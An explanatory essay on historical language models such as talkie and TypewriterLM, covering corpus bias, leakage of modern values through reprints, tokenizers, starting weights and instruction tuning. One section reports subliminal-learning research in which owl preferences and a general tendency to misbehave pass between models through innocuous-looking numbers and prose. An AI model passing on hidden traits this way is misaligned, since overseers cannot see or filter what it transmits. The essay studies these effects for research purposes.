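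Historians who criticise talkie focus on what its training texts leave out. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack argue that its makers took the texts that were easiest to get. White, male and elite writers probably dominate those texts, and digitisation has narrowed the record further. Much writing was never printed, much of what was printed has not been scanned, and most scanned handwriting has not been transcribed. Five months before the release, Farr asked two of talkie's makers how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. By her account, they showed little interest and considered the matter outside their scope for the time being.

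Polay and colleagues object mainly to how the result is presented. They asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it said no, because the races should be kept separate. The chat page introduces the model as a voice from 1930. Plenty of white Americans would have given that answer in 1930, when many states segregated their schools by law, so it is not evidence of a faulty corpus. But Black parents and teachers were alive in 1930 too, and a user can't tell from the answer that it reflects the views of only some people of the time. Talkie's makers declined to soften such answers because they said doing so would bias the model, and the historians replied that the choice of texts had already biased it.

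Another historian, who tested talkie before its release and was much more enthusiastic about it, found a similar slant. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often from London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. When 100 copies were asked what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. The chat version's tuning drew on Victorian etiquette books, which may explain part of these results, so the answers don't cleanly measure the corpus.

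The historians' criticism is largely right, but it describes a different problem from leakage. Leaving texts out changes the proportions of a corpus without adding any sentence written after the cutoff. The two problems can also have opposite effects on a model. If Polay and colleagues are right, omission makes talkie more prejudiced than people were in 1930, whereas leaked modern values would usually make it less prejudiced.

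Whether omissions or later additions matter more depends on the research question. Omissions matter more when estimating how common a view was in 1900, because a corpus with the wrong proportions will give the wrong estimate even if its makers have carefully removed later text. They matter less when testing whether a model can reject the subordination of women based on period sources. A skewed selection of texts from 1900 can make that conclusion easier or harder to reach, but the arguments for it would still date from 1900.

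Proportions do matter for that second researcher in one way, because selection can change how common dissent appears and even which answers count as dissenting. Suppose a library owns 1,000 old pamphlets on the position of women, and 50 of them argue for equality. For an anniversary of women's suffrage it scans all 50, and it has money left to scan 200 of the others. The share in favour of equality rises from 5% in the collection to 20% in the scans because of a librarian's present-day interests, even though every word is authentic. If the library had scanned only the 50, an answer in favour of equality would merely repeat the majority of its sources.

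### One invented page from printing to training

Suppose a mill-owner named Josiah Hartley published his memoirs in 1854, including the sentence "The mill-girls are a giddy set, and what they want is a firm master." A developer wants to use the book for a model with a cutoff of 1913. The library's copy is a 1962 reissue, but the catalog record gives only 1854, so the copy passes the date filter.

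| What happened to the page | When | Old or new at a 1913 cutoff | After cleaning with rules like TypewriterLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley wrote the sentence | 1854 | Old | Stays |
| A publisher of school readers changed "giddy" to "lively" | 1891 | Old, though not Hartley's word | Stays |
| A university press reprinted the school text and added a footnote | 1962 | New | Stays |
| The library stamped the page | 1963 | New | Goes |
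| A scanning project printed its web address at the foot | 2008 | New | Goes |
| A vision-language model read "firm" as "fair" | 2026 | New | Stays |

The editor's footnote of 1962 reads: "Hartley's contempt for the women he employed was common among mill-owners of his day, but it was as wrong then as it is now." At 124 characters it is long enough to survive the rule about short paragraphs. On the printed page, small type and a line separate it from Hartley's text. The transcription keeps neither, so the training data contains this:

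> The mill-girls are a lively set, and what they want is a fair master. Hartley's contempt for the women he employed was common among mill-owners of his day, but it was as wrong then as it is now.

The footnote is clearly value leakage, although it mentions no event or invention that would reveal its date. The word "fair" is also leakage, though it took only two character edits. It turns a demand for discipline into something like a plea for better treatment, which a researcher could easily mistake for dissent from the period. "Lively" also makes Hartley seem kinder than he was, but a reader in 1891 could have seen it, so it belongs in the corpus as evidence about that year.

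Comparing the text with a first edition would reveal both changed words and the footnote, but not that some of Hartley's workers had answered him in a penny pamphlet that no library kept.

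## Can a modern tokenizer or modern starting weights carry present-day values?

Later text can influence a historical model even after its corpus has been cleaned, because developers often reuse parts made for present-day models. Some reuse a tokenizer, while others start with the weights (parameters) of a present-day model and continue training it on old books. A modern tokenizer contains almost nothing that could affect a model's judgements, but modern weights carry whatever the first model learned, including its values.

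### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. The method splits the sample into words, and the words into single characters (strictly, bytes). It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

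Suppose the sample contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" three times.

| Step | Pairs and their counts | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 10, t+h 7, e+n 5 | he |
| 2 | t+he 7, he+n 5 | the |
| 3 | he+n 3, the+n 2 | hen |
| 4 | the+n 2 | then |

The tokenizer stores these merges and applies them in the same order to any new text. If the sample came from a poultry manual and contained "hen" nine times, he+n would have a count of 11 at the second step, and "hen" would become a token before "the". So the vocabulary depends on which strings were common in the text. A tokenizer fitted to recent web pages probably has a single token for "internet", while one fitted to books from 1850 splits it into smaller pieces.

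Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) work backwards from this record in *Data Mixture Inference*. They take sample texts from several categories, such as English and Python code, and ask what mixture would have produced a tokenizer's merges. If the tokenizer merged pair $m$ at some step, then $m$ was at least as frequent as every other pair $p$ at that point:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}$$

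Here $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,m}$ is the number of times the pair occurs in that category's sample after all earlier merges are applied. Thousands of merges yield a huge number of these inequalities, and a linear program finds the shares that violate them least.

The method was very accurate on tokenizers whose training mixture the researchers knew. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error works out to about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of source, such as books, web pages and code, it was about 1.3 points. For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's training text was 99% English and GPT-4o's was 39% non-English.

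A tokenizer therefore reveals something about the text it was trained on. An auditor could try to estimate the share of text from each decade, which Hayase and colleagues did not do, though English from 1900 and from 1950 would be harder to tell apart than English and Python. Even a perfect estimate would reflect only how often letters occur together. A collection of abolitionist speeches and a collection of slaveholders' replies might yield nearly the same vocabulary, since both would often use "slave", "liberty" and "property".

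### Modern tokens in a historical model

A model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and training adjusts it as the token occurs in different contexts. If a historical corpus never contains "internet", training never gives that token a meaning. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that, in models with separate input and output vectors for each token, an unseen token's input vector stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training settings reduce unused values. Its output vector does change, because each training step lowers the probability of tokens that did not come next, and the model learns to avoid producing the unseen token.

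Land and Bartolo searched many models for these under-trained tokens. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. The gap would probably be much wider for a model that combined a present-day tokenizer with text from before 1913.

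Tokens that never appear in the training corpus waste parameters and can cause garbled output when they occur in a user's prompt. They also reduce the information a historical model has about the present. A period tokenizer would split "smartphone" into pieces such as "smart", which might give the model some clue to the meaning, but a modern tokenizer may encode the whole word as a single untrained token.

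In OLMo, Land and Bartolo's measures correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training. An auditor could therefore treat a well-trained vector for "internet", in a model whose corpus should end in 1913, as a sign of later text. The same check is useless for "equality", which was a common word long before 1913.

Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting TypewriterLM's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to their own corpus. They kept one modern part, the rule from OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer that cuts text into words before merging starts. The rule depends only on letters, digits, spaces and punctuation. It keeps "don't" whole but cuts the poetic "o'er" in two, and it breaks the year 1848 into "184" and "8". Splitting years might make dates slightly harder to learn, but it's hard to see how the rule could change a model's output about women's suffrage.

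A tokenizer fitted entirely to old books can also end up with modern words in its vocabulary if modern text remains in the corpus. For example, "Google" may become a token if enough "Digitized by Google" notices are left in.

### What a mismatched tokenizer distorts

Kocur measured the mismatch for Polish. On a set of terms from after 1918, the period tokenizer needed 1.93 times as many tokens per byte as the tokenizer of Bielik, a modern Polish model. It still needed 1.16 times as many on period terms, because its vocabulary has only 8,000 tokens and Bielik's has 32,000. When Kocur fitted a 32,000-token vocabulary to the same corpus, it averaged 4.21 bytes per token on unseen period text, against 3.69 for Bielik's. Dividing 1.93 by 1.16 to adjust for vocabulary size gives about 1.7, a fairer estimate of how much the vocabulary's age increases the token count on modern terms.

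A tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces fits less of it into the model's context. It also distorts scores per token, though not bits per byte. Kocur also checked whether the way modern words were split could explain why the Polish model assigned them so much lower probability than Bielik did. On terms that both tokenizers split identically, the difference between the models' era gaps was 3.256 bits per byte, close to the 3.188 for all terms. But only two modern terms met that condition, so the check is limited evidence against that explanation.

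A careless researcher could still mistake a difference between tokenizers for a difference in values. Suppose the researcher has two models complete "Women are men's" and compares the probability of "equals". One tokenizer may represent the word as one token and the other as three, so comparing only the first token's probability could produce this error. Multiplying the probabilities of all the word's tokens avoids it.

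### Starting from modern weights

A present-day model has already been trained on modern text, even if its continued training uses only old books. Starting from such a model is attractive because it can already write grammatically and fluently, but its parameters also reflect everything else in its first training corpus, and nothing in the continued training specifically removes later knowledge.

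Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods, with 10 million tokens of training text for each. For each period, they trained a small model from scratch, with its own tokenizer, and adapted Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B. They gave the models sentences with the last word missing, and used the *Oxford English Dictionary* to find the year in which the missing word first appeared in that sense.

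One sentence described the police towing a car to a "pound", a sense of the word that the dictionary dates to 1970. The adapted model for 1750–1820 ranked "pound" as the most likely word, while the model trained from scratch on the same period did not rank it in the top 100.

A stronger model completes more sentences of every kind, so Fittschen and colleagues divided each model's success on later senses by its success on earlier ones. The adapted models for the early periods still did far too well on later senses. The models trained from scratch had less knowledge from later periods, but their grammar was weaker. They scored 0.70 to 0.74 on a standard test where the adapted models scored above 0.8.

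Adaptation can also hide historical change. In one sentence, pigs fall ill with a disease that people call "cholera". The models trained from scratch ranked the word about 12th for 1750–1820 and outside the top 100 for 1910–1940, by which time "cholera" mainly meant one human disease. The adapted models ranked it between 11th and 19th in every period. If adaptation affects moral language in the same way, a series of adapted models would make values look more stable than they were.

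The experiment also produced a false alarm. The 1750–1820 model trained from scratch ranked "line" 14th in a sentence ending "the end of the line", a figurative use the dictionary dates to 1948. Its training text never contained that construction, but it did mention family lines that ended and lines of soldiers. A model can sometimes produce a later usage by combining older ones, without any leakage.

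In these adaptations, Fittschen and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. Heavier training on more text might overwrite more of the original model. In *Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages*, Manjavacas and Fonteyn tested adaptation on a far larger scale, using BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences. They trained one version, MacBERTh, from scratch on 3.9 billion words of English from about 1450 to 1950, and adapted another by continuing to train ordinary BERT on the same texts.

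MacBERTh was generally the stronger model. In labelling parts of speech in English letters from 1450 to 1700, its lead was largest when there were few labelled training examples. With the most examples, the adapted BERT did worse than unadapted BERT on words it had already seen. However, another BERT, which the Alan Turing Institute adapted on 5.1 billion tokens from 1760 to 1900, matched MacBERTh once it had 100 files of labelled examples.

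Manjavacas and Fonteyn suspect that BERT's modern vocabulary was a bottleneck, because it breaks old spellings into uninformative pieces. Their adapted model started with both a modern vocabulary and modern weights, so the comparison can't show which did more harm. Results on labelling parts of speech are also weak evidence about values.

### Period style and modern content

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) come closer to values in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914 in the same style. Another model, trained to estimate when American English texts were written, then estimated a date for each continuation. The researchers compared these estimates with those for real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

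| Model | Divergence from real period prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, given 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, trained from scratch on books of 1880–1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, further trained on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

Prompting clearly failed, and more examples did not help. Kocur found something similar with spelling. When told to continue a 1905 Polish newspaper in the spelling of its day, two modern models still used the later "-cja" endings at least about 97% of the time. Four sample passages with none of these endings lowered Bielik's rate only to 45%, whereas the largest period model's rate fell to 3%.

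Judged only by the date estimates, the adapted GPT-4o-mini was even closer to the period than GPT-1914. But automatic date estimates probably depend on superficial features of style. Underwood and colleagues therefore chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. Some passages differ from present-day views in fact, such as on the cause of beriberi, and others in attitude, such as descriptions of non-European places that turn into racial generalisation. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers based on these passages and always tested it on questions left out of its training.

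Expert readers judged 80% of the adapted model's answers plausible for 1914, against 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for unadapted GPT-4o-mini. They found the task hard and agreed with each other only moderately. One difficulty was the question "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" In a second test, readers tried to pick the real passage from a set of four. They chose correctly 56% of the time and mistook the adapted model's answer for the real passage 30% of the time.

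The experts' results do not separate attitudes from facts, so they can't show how many of the failures were moral ones. Neither test with human readers included GPT-1914, which leaves open whether training from scratch would have fooled them more often. Underwood and colleagues describe training from scratch as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. This is too strong, because catalogue dates are often misleading, but the method does at least rule out modern starting weights as a source of anachronism.

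The main danger for research on values is that adaptation can change a model's style more thoroughly than its content. A present-day judgement is harder to recognise in convincing Edwardian prose than in a chatbot's.

### Nine centuries from one starting point

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used adaptation to study moral progress. They continued training two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, which gave 18 models. They then tuned the models to answer requests, asked them thousands of moral questions, and converted the answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

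Models of distant centuries generally differed more in their views about the nature of the world than models of neighbouring centuries did, so the old text had some effect. On basic moral foundations, such as care and fairness, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these parts of morality have been relatively stable through history. But the nine models share the same modern starting weights, which could also explain the agreement. The researchers acknowledge that the models have "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values.

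When asked about God and the King, the larger 13th-century model generated the answer "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern reference work would describe other people's beliefs this way, but a 13th-century subject would more likely have stated the belief as true.

The starting weights may not be the only cause. Qiu and colleagues had a present-day model, Mistral-7B, clean the historical texts and translate old English into modern English. One text in the corpus, dated 1269, is an English version of a story about Saint Francis that opens with a modern transcriber's note. To find out how much the starting weights matter, someone could train a model from scratch on the same cleaned 19th-century text and ask it the same questions. If its answers on care and fairness differed from the 21st-century model's much more than the existing 19th-century model's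 do, much of the apparent stability would come from Llama 3.

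## What does instruction tuning on present-day data do to a historical model?

A historical model trained from scratch on a clean corpus, with its own tokenizer, still needs instruction tuning before it can hold a conversation. This requires many requests paired with suitable answers. Nobody wrote such a collection in 1913, so developers have to make one, and the easiest ways are to use present-day examples or a present-day model.

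Levine and colleagues rejected ready-made examples for talkie because these would "bake in anachronistic knowledge, style, and expectations" about how a chat assistant should behave. Some of those expectations are moral. A present-day assistant usually sets out several views on a disputed question and avoids taking sides. A clergyman of 1900 asked whether the races were equal would probably have seen no need to do that. A model that learns the assistant's manner also learns a modern norm for handling moral disagreement.

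### Answers, questions and preferences

Instruction tuning can introduce modern values through the answers, the questions, or the preferences of whoever chooses between answers. The answers are the obvious route, because training makes every word in them more probable. If a present-day model writes in an answer that all people deserve equal respect, the historical model learns to write that too.

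Developers usually don't train a model to produce the questions, but a question can change what the model learns from an answer. Suppose a developer takes the sentence "Women are not fit to vote" from a book of 1880. The model learns to assert the claim if the sentence answers "Are women fit to vote?", but learns to report someone else's opinion if it answers "What did opponents of women's suffrage believe?" The answer is authentic in both cases, but a present-day writer may well feel more comfortable asking the second question.

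Preference data is the hardest to trace because it adds no text. If the historical model writes two answers and a judge picks one, every word comes from the historical model, but the judge's choice still affects which kind of answer the model will give more often.

### How talkie learned to chat

Levine and colleagues tuned talkie in three stages. The first used old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables, whose regular structure makes them easy to convert into requests and answers. A recipe's title, for example, becomes a request, and the recipe becomes its answer. The books they picture are *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), a parlour guide from about 1895, a letter-writing manual from 1900, and a book of practical formulas from 1914, all well before the cutoff. This stage can still change the model's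 values, since etiquette manuals tell readers how to behave and a model tuned on them may become primmer than its corpus, but this would be a Victorian influence rather than a leak of modern values.

The next stage introduced present-day models. Levine and colleagues generated prompts for tasks such as summarising documents, answering direct requests for information and holding multi-turn conversations. Talkie wrote answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. During training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions on held-out prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Because Claude supplied both the preferences used in training and the ratings, the rise partly measures how far talkie had adapted to Claude's preferences.

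Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with talkie, and Levine and colleagues trained talkie on a selection of them to correct its remaining minor flaws. They used rejection sampling, which means generating more conversations than needed and discarding the worse ones. They don't say who or what chose the conversations, or by what standard.

Talkie's developers tried to keep modern influence out, but they concede that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of the judging stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites and in chatbot answers. The developers hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges. That would remove Claude's preferences, but the new judges could pass on any modern values that had leaked into their training corpus.

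### What a judge can change without writing a word

The method behind the judging stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one answer to the other. Levine and colleagues used the online form, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the judge as training proceeds. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

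$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the judge preferred, and $y_l$ the answer that lost.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
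- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become.
- $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. A small value lets it move further.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
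- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to about 0.63. The formula includes the judge's choice but not the reason for it, so an answer preferred for its clarity has the same effect on the loss as one preferred because it was kind to women.

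Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question about women's rights, one egalitarian and one not, and the judge prefers the egalitarian answer with probability $q$. The loss is smallest when

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where the odds are those of the egalitarian answer against the other. If the judge prefers it just 55% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold. An answer that the model used to give 2% of the time would then appear about 13% of the time. Real training usually stops before it reaches this point, and Levine and colleagues don't report the $\beta$ they used, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate its effect on talkie.

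Multiplying odds of zero still gives zero, so a judge can't make the model give an answer that it never produces. But a judge can make a view that is rare in the corpus common in the model's answers, whether it comes from a suffragist of 1890 or a leaked preface of 1960.

It is unclear how much this affected talkie's moral answers. The 7B model's habit of writing lists suggests that tuning can pass on preferences that weren't in the judge's instructions. But the judge had many more chances to reward lists than modern morals, because nearly every answer has a layout, while few summaries or factual replies take a moral stand. Tuning didn't replace all of talkie's period attitudes, since the chat version still told the historians Polay, Farr and Jack that a Black professor should not teach its child.

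### TypewriterLM's rule about words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the answers altogether. They argue that removing references to later events is not enough, because a present-day model's choice of words is modern even when its subject is not. Their rule, which they call lexical grounding, accepts an answer only if its words come from one particular old passage or from a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Any number in the answer must also occur in the passage. In symbols:

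$$\text{accept } y \iff W(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A \quad\text{and}\quad N(y) \subseteq N(p)$$

Here $W(y)$ is the set of words in the answer $y$, $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage $p$, and $A$ is the list of function words. $N(y)$ and $N(p)$ are the numbers in each. A program checks every answer and discards those that fail, with small allowances for changed word endings and for scanning faults, such as a word split across two pages.

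An invented passage reads, "Some writers hold that women are fit to vote. I hold that women are not fit to govern a kitchen." The table applies the rule to four possible answers.

| Possible answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women are not fit to vote. | Accepted | Every word is in the passage |
| Women are hardly fit for the franchise. | Rejected | "Hardly" and "franchise" are not in the passage, though both are good period words |
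| Women deserve equal rights. | Rejected | "Deserve", "equal" and "rights" are not in the passage |
| Women are fit to vote. | Accepted | Every word is in the passage, though its author believed the opposite |

The rule blocks words such as "sexism", which a passage from before 1913 is unlikely to contain. It is also stricter than a general period dictionary, since it rejects old words that do not appear in the passage. But it checks only vocabulary, so an answer can reverse its source's meaning and still pass. How often this happens is unknown. Luo and colleagues describe the answers as coming directly from the old documents, and many may be close to verbatim.

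Luo and colleagues built two tuning sets this way. For the smaller one, a language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and by how well they worked on their own, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and human reviewers checked the questions for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. The researchers also added 30 longer dialogues. Half came from old catechisms and writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the speeches copied word for word.

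For the larger set, they used the 1,000 pairs to train TypewriterLM to write questions, then had it write them for a much larger collection of grounded answers. A language model judged whether each pair was coherent, and 287,860 pairs passed. Claude didn't write any of these questions, but TypewriterLM learned to write them from questions Claude had written.

So present-day models still had two kinds of influence. Claude's questions could have framed harsh period claims as other people's opinions. The judge could also have preferred agreeable passages. The word rule can't prevent this, because an agreeable passage from 1870 contains only words from 1870. If the judge kept 60% of kindly passages about colonial peoples and 30% of contemptuous ones, an evenly divided pool would become a tuning set that was two-thirds kindly. Present-day chat models are heavily trained not to produce contempt,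 so a judge built from one might well rate a contemptuous passage as a poor answer even if it is clearly written.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. The human reviewers offered some protection, but Luo and colleagues don't mention asking them whether the selection was balanced. An experiment that requires no training would settle much of the question. Researchers could give the judge pairs of period passages that take opposite sides on a moral question but match in length and clarity, and see which side scores higher.

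The word rule seems to reduce quality somewhat. On 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, GPT-4o-mini chose TypewriterLM over GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases when TypewriterLM was tuned on the smaller set, and in 42.0% when it was tuned on the larger one. GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters, but it learned from answers that modern language models wrote without this rule.

### Modern answers in other historical models

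GPT-1900's developer, who publishes as mhla, released several chat versions of the model. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3* describes the default version as answering "as a thoughtful 19th-century mind would". A second version is meant for physics. Its model card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes a tuning set of 32,489 conversations without strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments".

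Read literally, "period-inappropriate" means out of place in the nineteenth century, so the filter should have removed modern morals. The label also suggests that the conversations contained modern morals before filtering, as one would expect if modern models wrote them. But the filter removed all strong opinions, including those a Victorian would have held. A model tuned on what is left may therefore express few moral views, because of the filter and not the period. A smaller problem with the physics version is that, before this tuning, its developer trained it further on physics texts from before 1905, although the cutoff in the model's name is 1900.

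Mr. Chatterbox shows why developers turn to modern answers. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, recounts that its developer, Trip Venturella, first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they didn't yield enough dialogue pairs. He then extracted dialogue from the Victorian books, with poor results. He finally succeeded by having Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini write synthetic conversations. Willison regretfully concludes that this weakens the claim that the model had no training inputs from after 1899.

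Belshaw's *A Victorian-era LLM* quotes a claim that the model's "vocabulary, ideas, and worldview are formed exclusively from nineteenth-century literature". This is true of the base model, but users talk to the chat version, which learned how to answer people from two models of the 2020s.

Göttlich and colleagues aim to turn the Ranke-4B base model into a chat model while interfering as little as possible with the normative judgments it acquired from the old texts, an approach they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". They report fine-tuning only on texts from before each model's cutoff. But they had not yet published the full training pipeline when they described the models in *History LLMs*, so it isn't clear who wrote the questions or whether a present-day model helped select the answers. TypewriterLM's case shows that both can matter even when every answer is old.

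| Model and tuning | Source of the answers | Source of the questions | Who or what selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, first stage | Reference books from before 1931 | Made from the same books | Not stated |
| talkie, second stage | talkie | Synthetic, writer not stated | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| talkie, third stage | talkie | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated |
| TypewriterLM, smaller set | Old passages, under the word rule | Mostly Claude Opus | A language model, then human reviewers |
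| TypewriterLM, larger set | Old passages, under the word rule | TypewriterLM, trained on Claude's questions | A language model |
| GPT-1900 | Modern language models | Not stated | A filter against opinions, in the "Safe" version |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Not stated |
| Ranke-4B | Texts from before the cutoff, according to its makers | Not stated | Not stated |

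### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, its preference for owls increased substantially. A general tendency to behave badly passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

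According to Anthropic's account, teacher and student in these experiments start from the same initial model. Scientific American reports that the transfer worked only when the underlying networks were very similar, for instance when both were versions of one base model. This is probably because the parameters of two such models correspond, so training that pulls the student towards the teacher's numbers also pulls it towards the teacher in other respects. If the transfer worked between any two models, Claude could pass modern values to a historical model even through an innocuous recipe. The magazine also quotes a sceptic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the traits.

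Claude and the historical models here do not meet the condition of a shared start, because the historical models' developers trained them from scratch on different text. The condition does hold when a historical model learns from its own output. In its third stage, talkie trained on conversations it had helped to write after Claude's judging. If the judging had given talkie a modern trait, those conversations could have reinforced it even where they dealt only with cookery. The same would apply to a future judge made from talkie's base model if that judge also wrote training text.

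However, ordinary prose can carry traits between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed a favourable attitude to Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Stalin or Ronald Reagan from one family of models to another. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 1,000 everyday questions, and the researchers tuned other models on the answers that didn't name a model or a company. The tuned models often identified themselves as GPT or Claude.

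These results are closer to what happened with GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox, which were trained on whole answers by modern models, but they don't transfer directly. A student model from the 2020s has probably been trained on a great deal of text about Claude, so a few hundred answers in Claude's style may be enough to bring out what it has already learned. A historical model has no chatbots in its training text. Such answers might instead lead it to imitate the nearest period character, perhaps an earnest and liberal-minded schoolmaster, in his opinions as well as his tone. Nobody seems to have tested this.

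Researchers are also still working out when the original effect occurs. One dispute concerns LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* finds that, with the right settings, the effect occurs whether the added set is small or large, and also when the whole model is trained. Luo and colleagues used LoRA for TypewriterLM and also retrained its token vectors and output layer, training 5.6% of the parameters in total. If these findings are correct, neither LoRA nor full training protects against the effect when teacher and student start from the same parameters.

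### What has been measured before and after tuning

We found no published comparison of a historical model's values before and after tuning. Existing comparisons cover facts and general fluency. For instance, tuned versions recall many more historical events than their base models do, so tuning can bring out material that the base model already contained but rarely produced. It might bring out moral opinions in the same way.

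Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a small tuning set can cause more drift from historical language than a large one. They scored descriptions of events from before the cutoff in bits per byte, where a higher figure means the text was less predictable to the model. The base version of TypewriterLM scored 1.235, and the version tuned once on 287,860 pairs scored almost the same, at 1.227. The version tuned on only 1,030 pairs, with fifteen passes through them, scored 1.958. Luo and colleagues had kept that set small partly to limit drift from the historical language the model had learned, but by this measure the model drifted much further. The test used plain descriptions and not conversations, so part of the rise may only reflect a model that had become used to a chat format. The test also doesn't measure the direction in which any moral views moved.

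The models needed for a first measurement of values are already public. *talkie 13b*, a list published by talkie's makers, talkie-lm, includes the base model and the finished chat version. mhla lists two early versions of GPT-1900 labeled "sft-modern" and "sft-period" ("sft" usually means tuning on example answers). If the labels are accurate, the two differ mainly in whether their examples were modern or old, and a researcher could put the same moral questions to both. The talkie list lacks the version that would be most useful, which is the model after it was trained on the etiquette manuals but before any training that involved Claude.

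## How much leaked text is enough to change a model's answers?

Kocur estimates from library records that the residue makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the Polish corpus. Even this small a fraction could still affect a model's answers about women or empire, because the corpus has about 6.75 billion tokens. The residue would be roughly 2.7 to 26 million tokens, or 1.2 to 12 million words. That is as much text as 12 to 120 novels of ordinary length, and the models trained on it twice. The same percentages of talkie's training text would be about 100 million to a billion tokens, although nobody has published an estimate of talkie's residue.

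### How often a model has to read a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They chose these facts at random, so they could calculate how much information a model had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. These figures measure total capacity, so they don't give the minimum number of exposures needed to learn a single fact.

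Other text in the corpus makes learning much harder. When seven-eighths of the training text described a vast number of other invented people, a model's capacity for facts repeated 100 times fell by a factor of up to 20. The same two researchers had also found earlier that a model could recite a fact that was always worded the same way in its training text, but could almost never use it to answer a question. A model may therefore learn less from one modern introduction reprinted in ten volumes than from ten introductions that make the same point in different words.

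*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. The researchers mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up a quarter of its training text or less. Even after training on each biography about 3,000 times at a share of 20%, the model recalled almost none of the facts. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever most improves its predictions. Below some share, they argue, learning the biographies improves predictions less than using that capacity for the web text.

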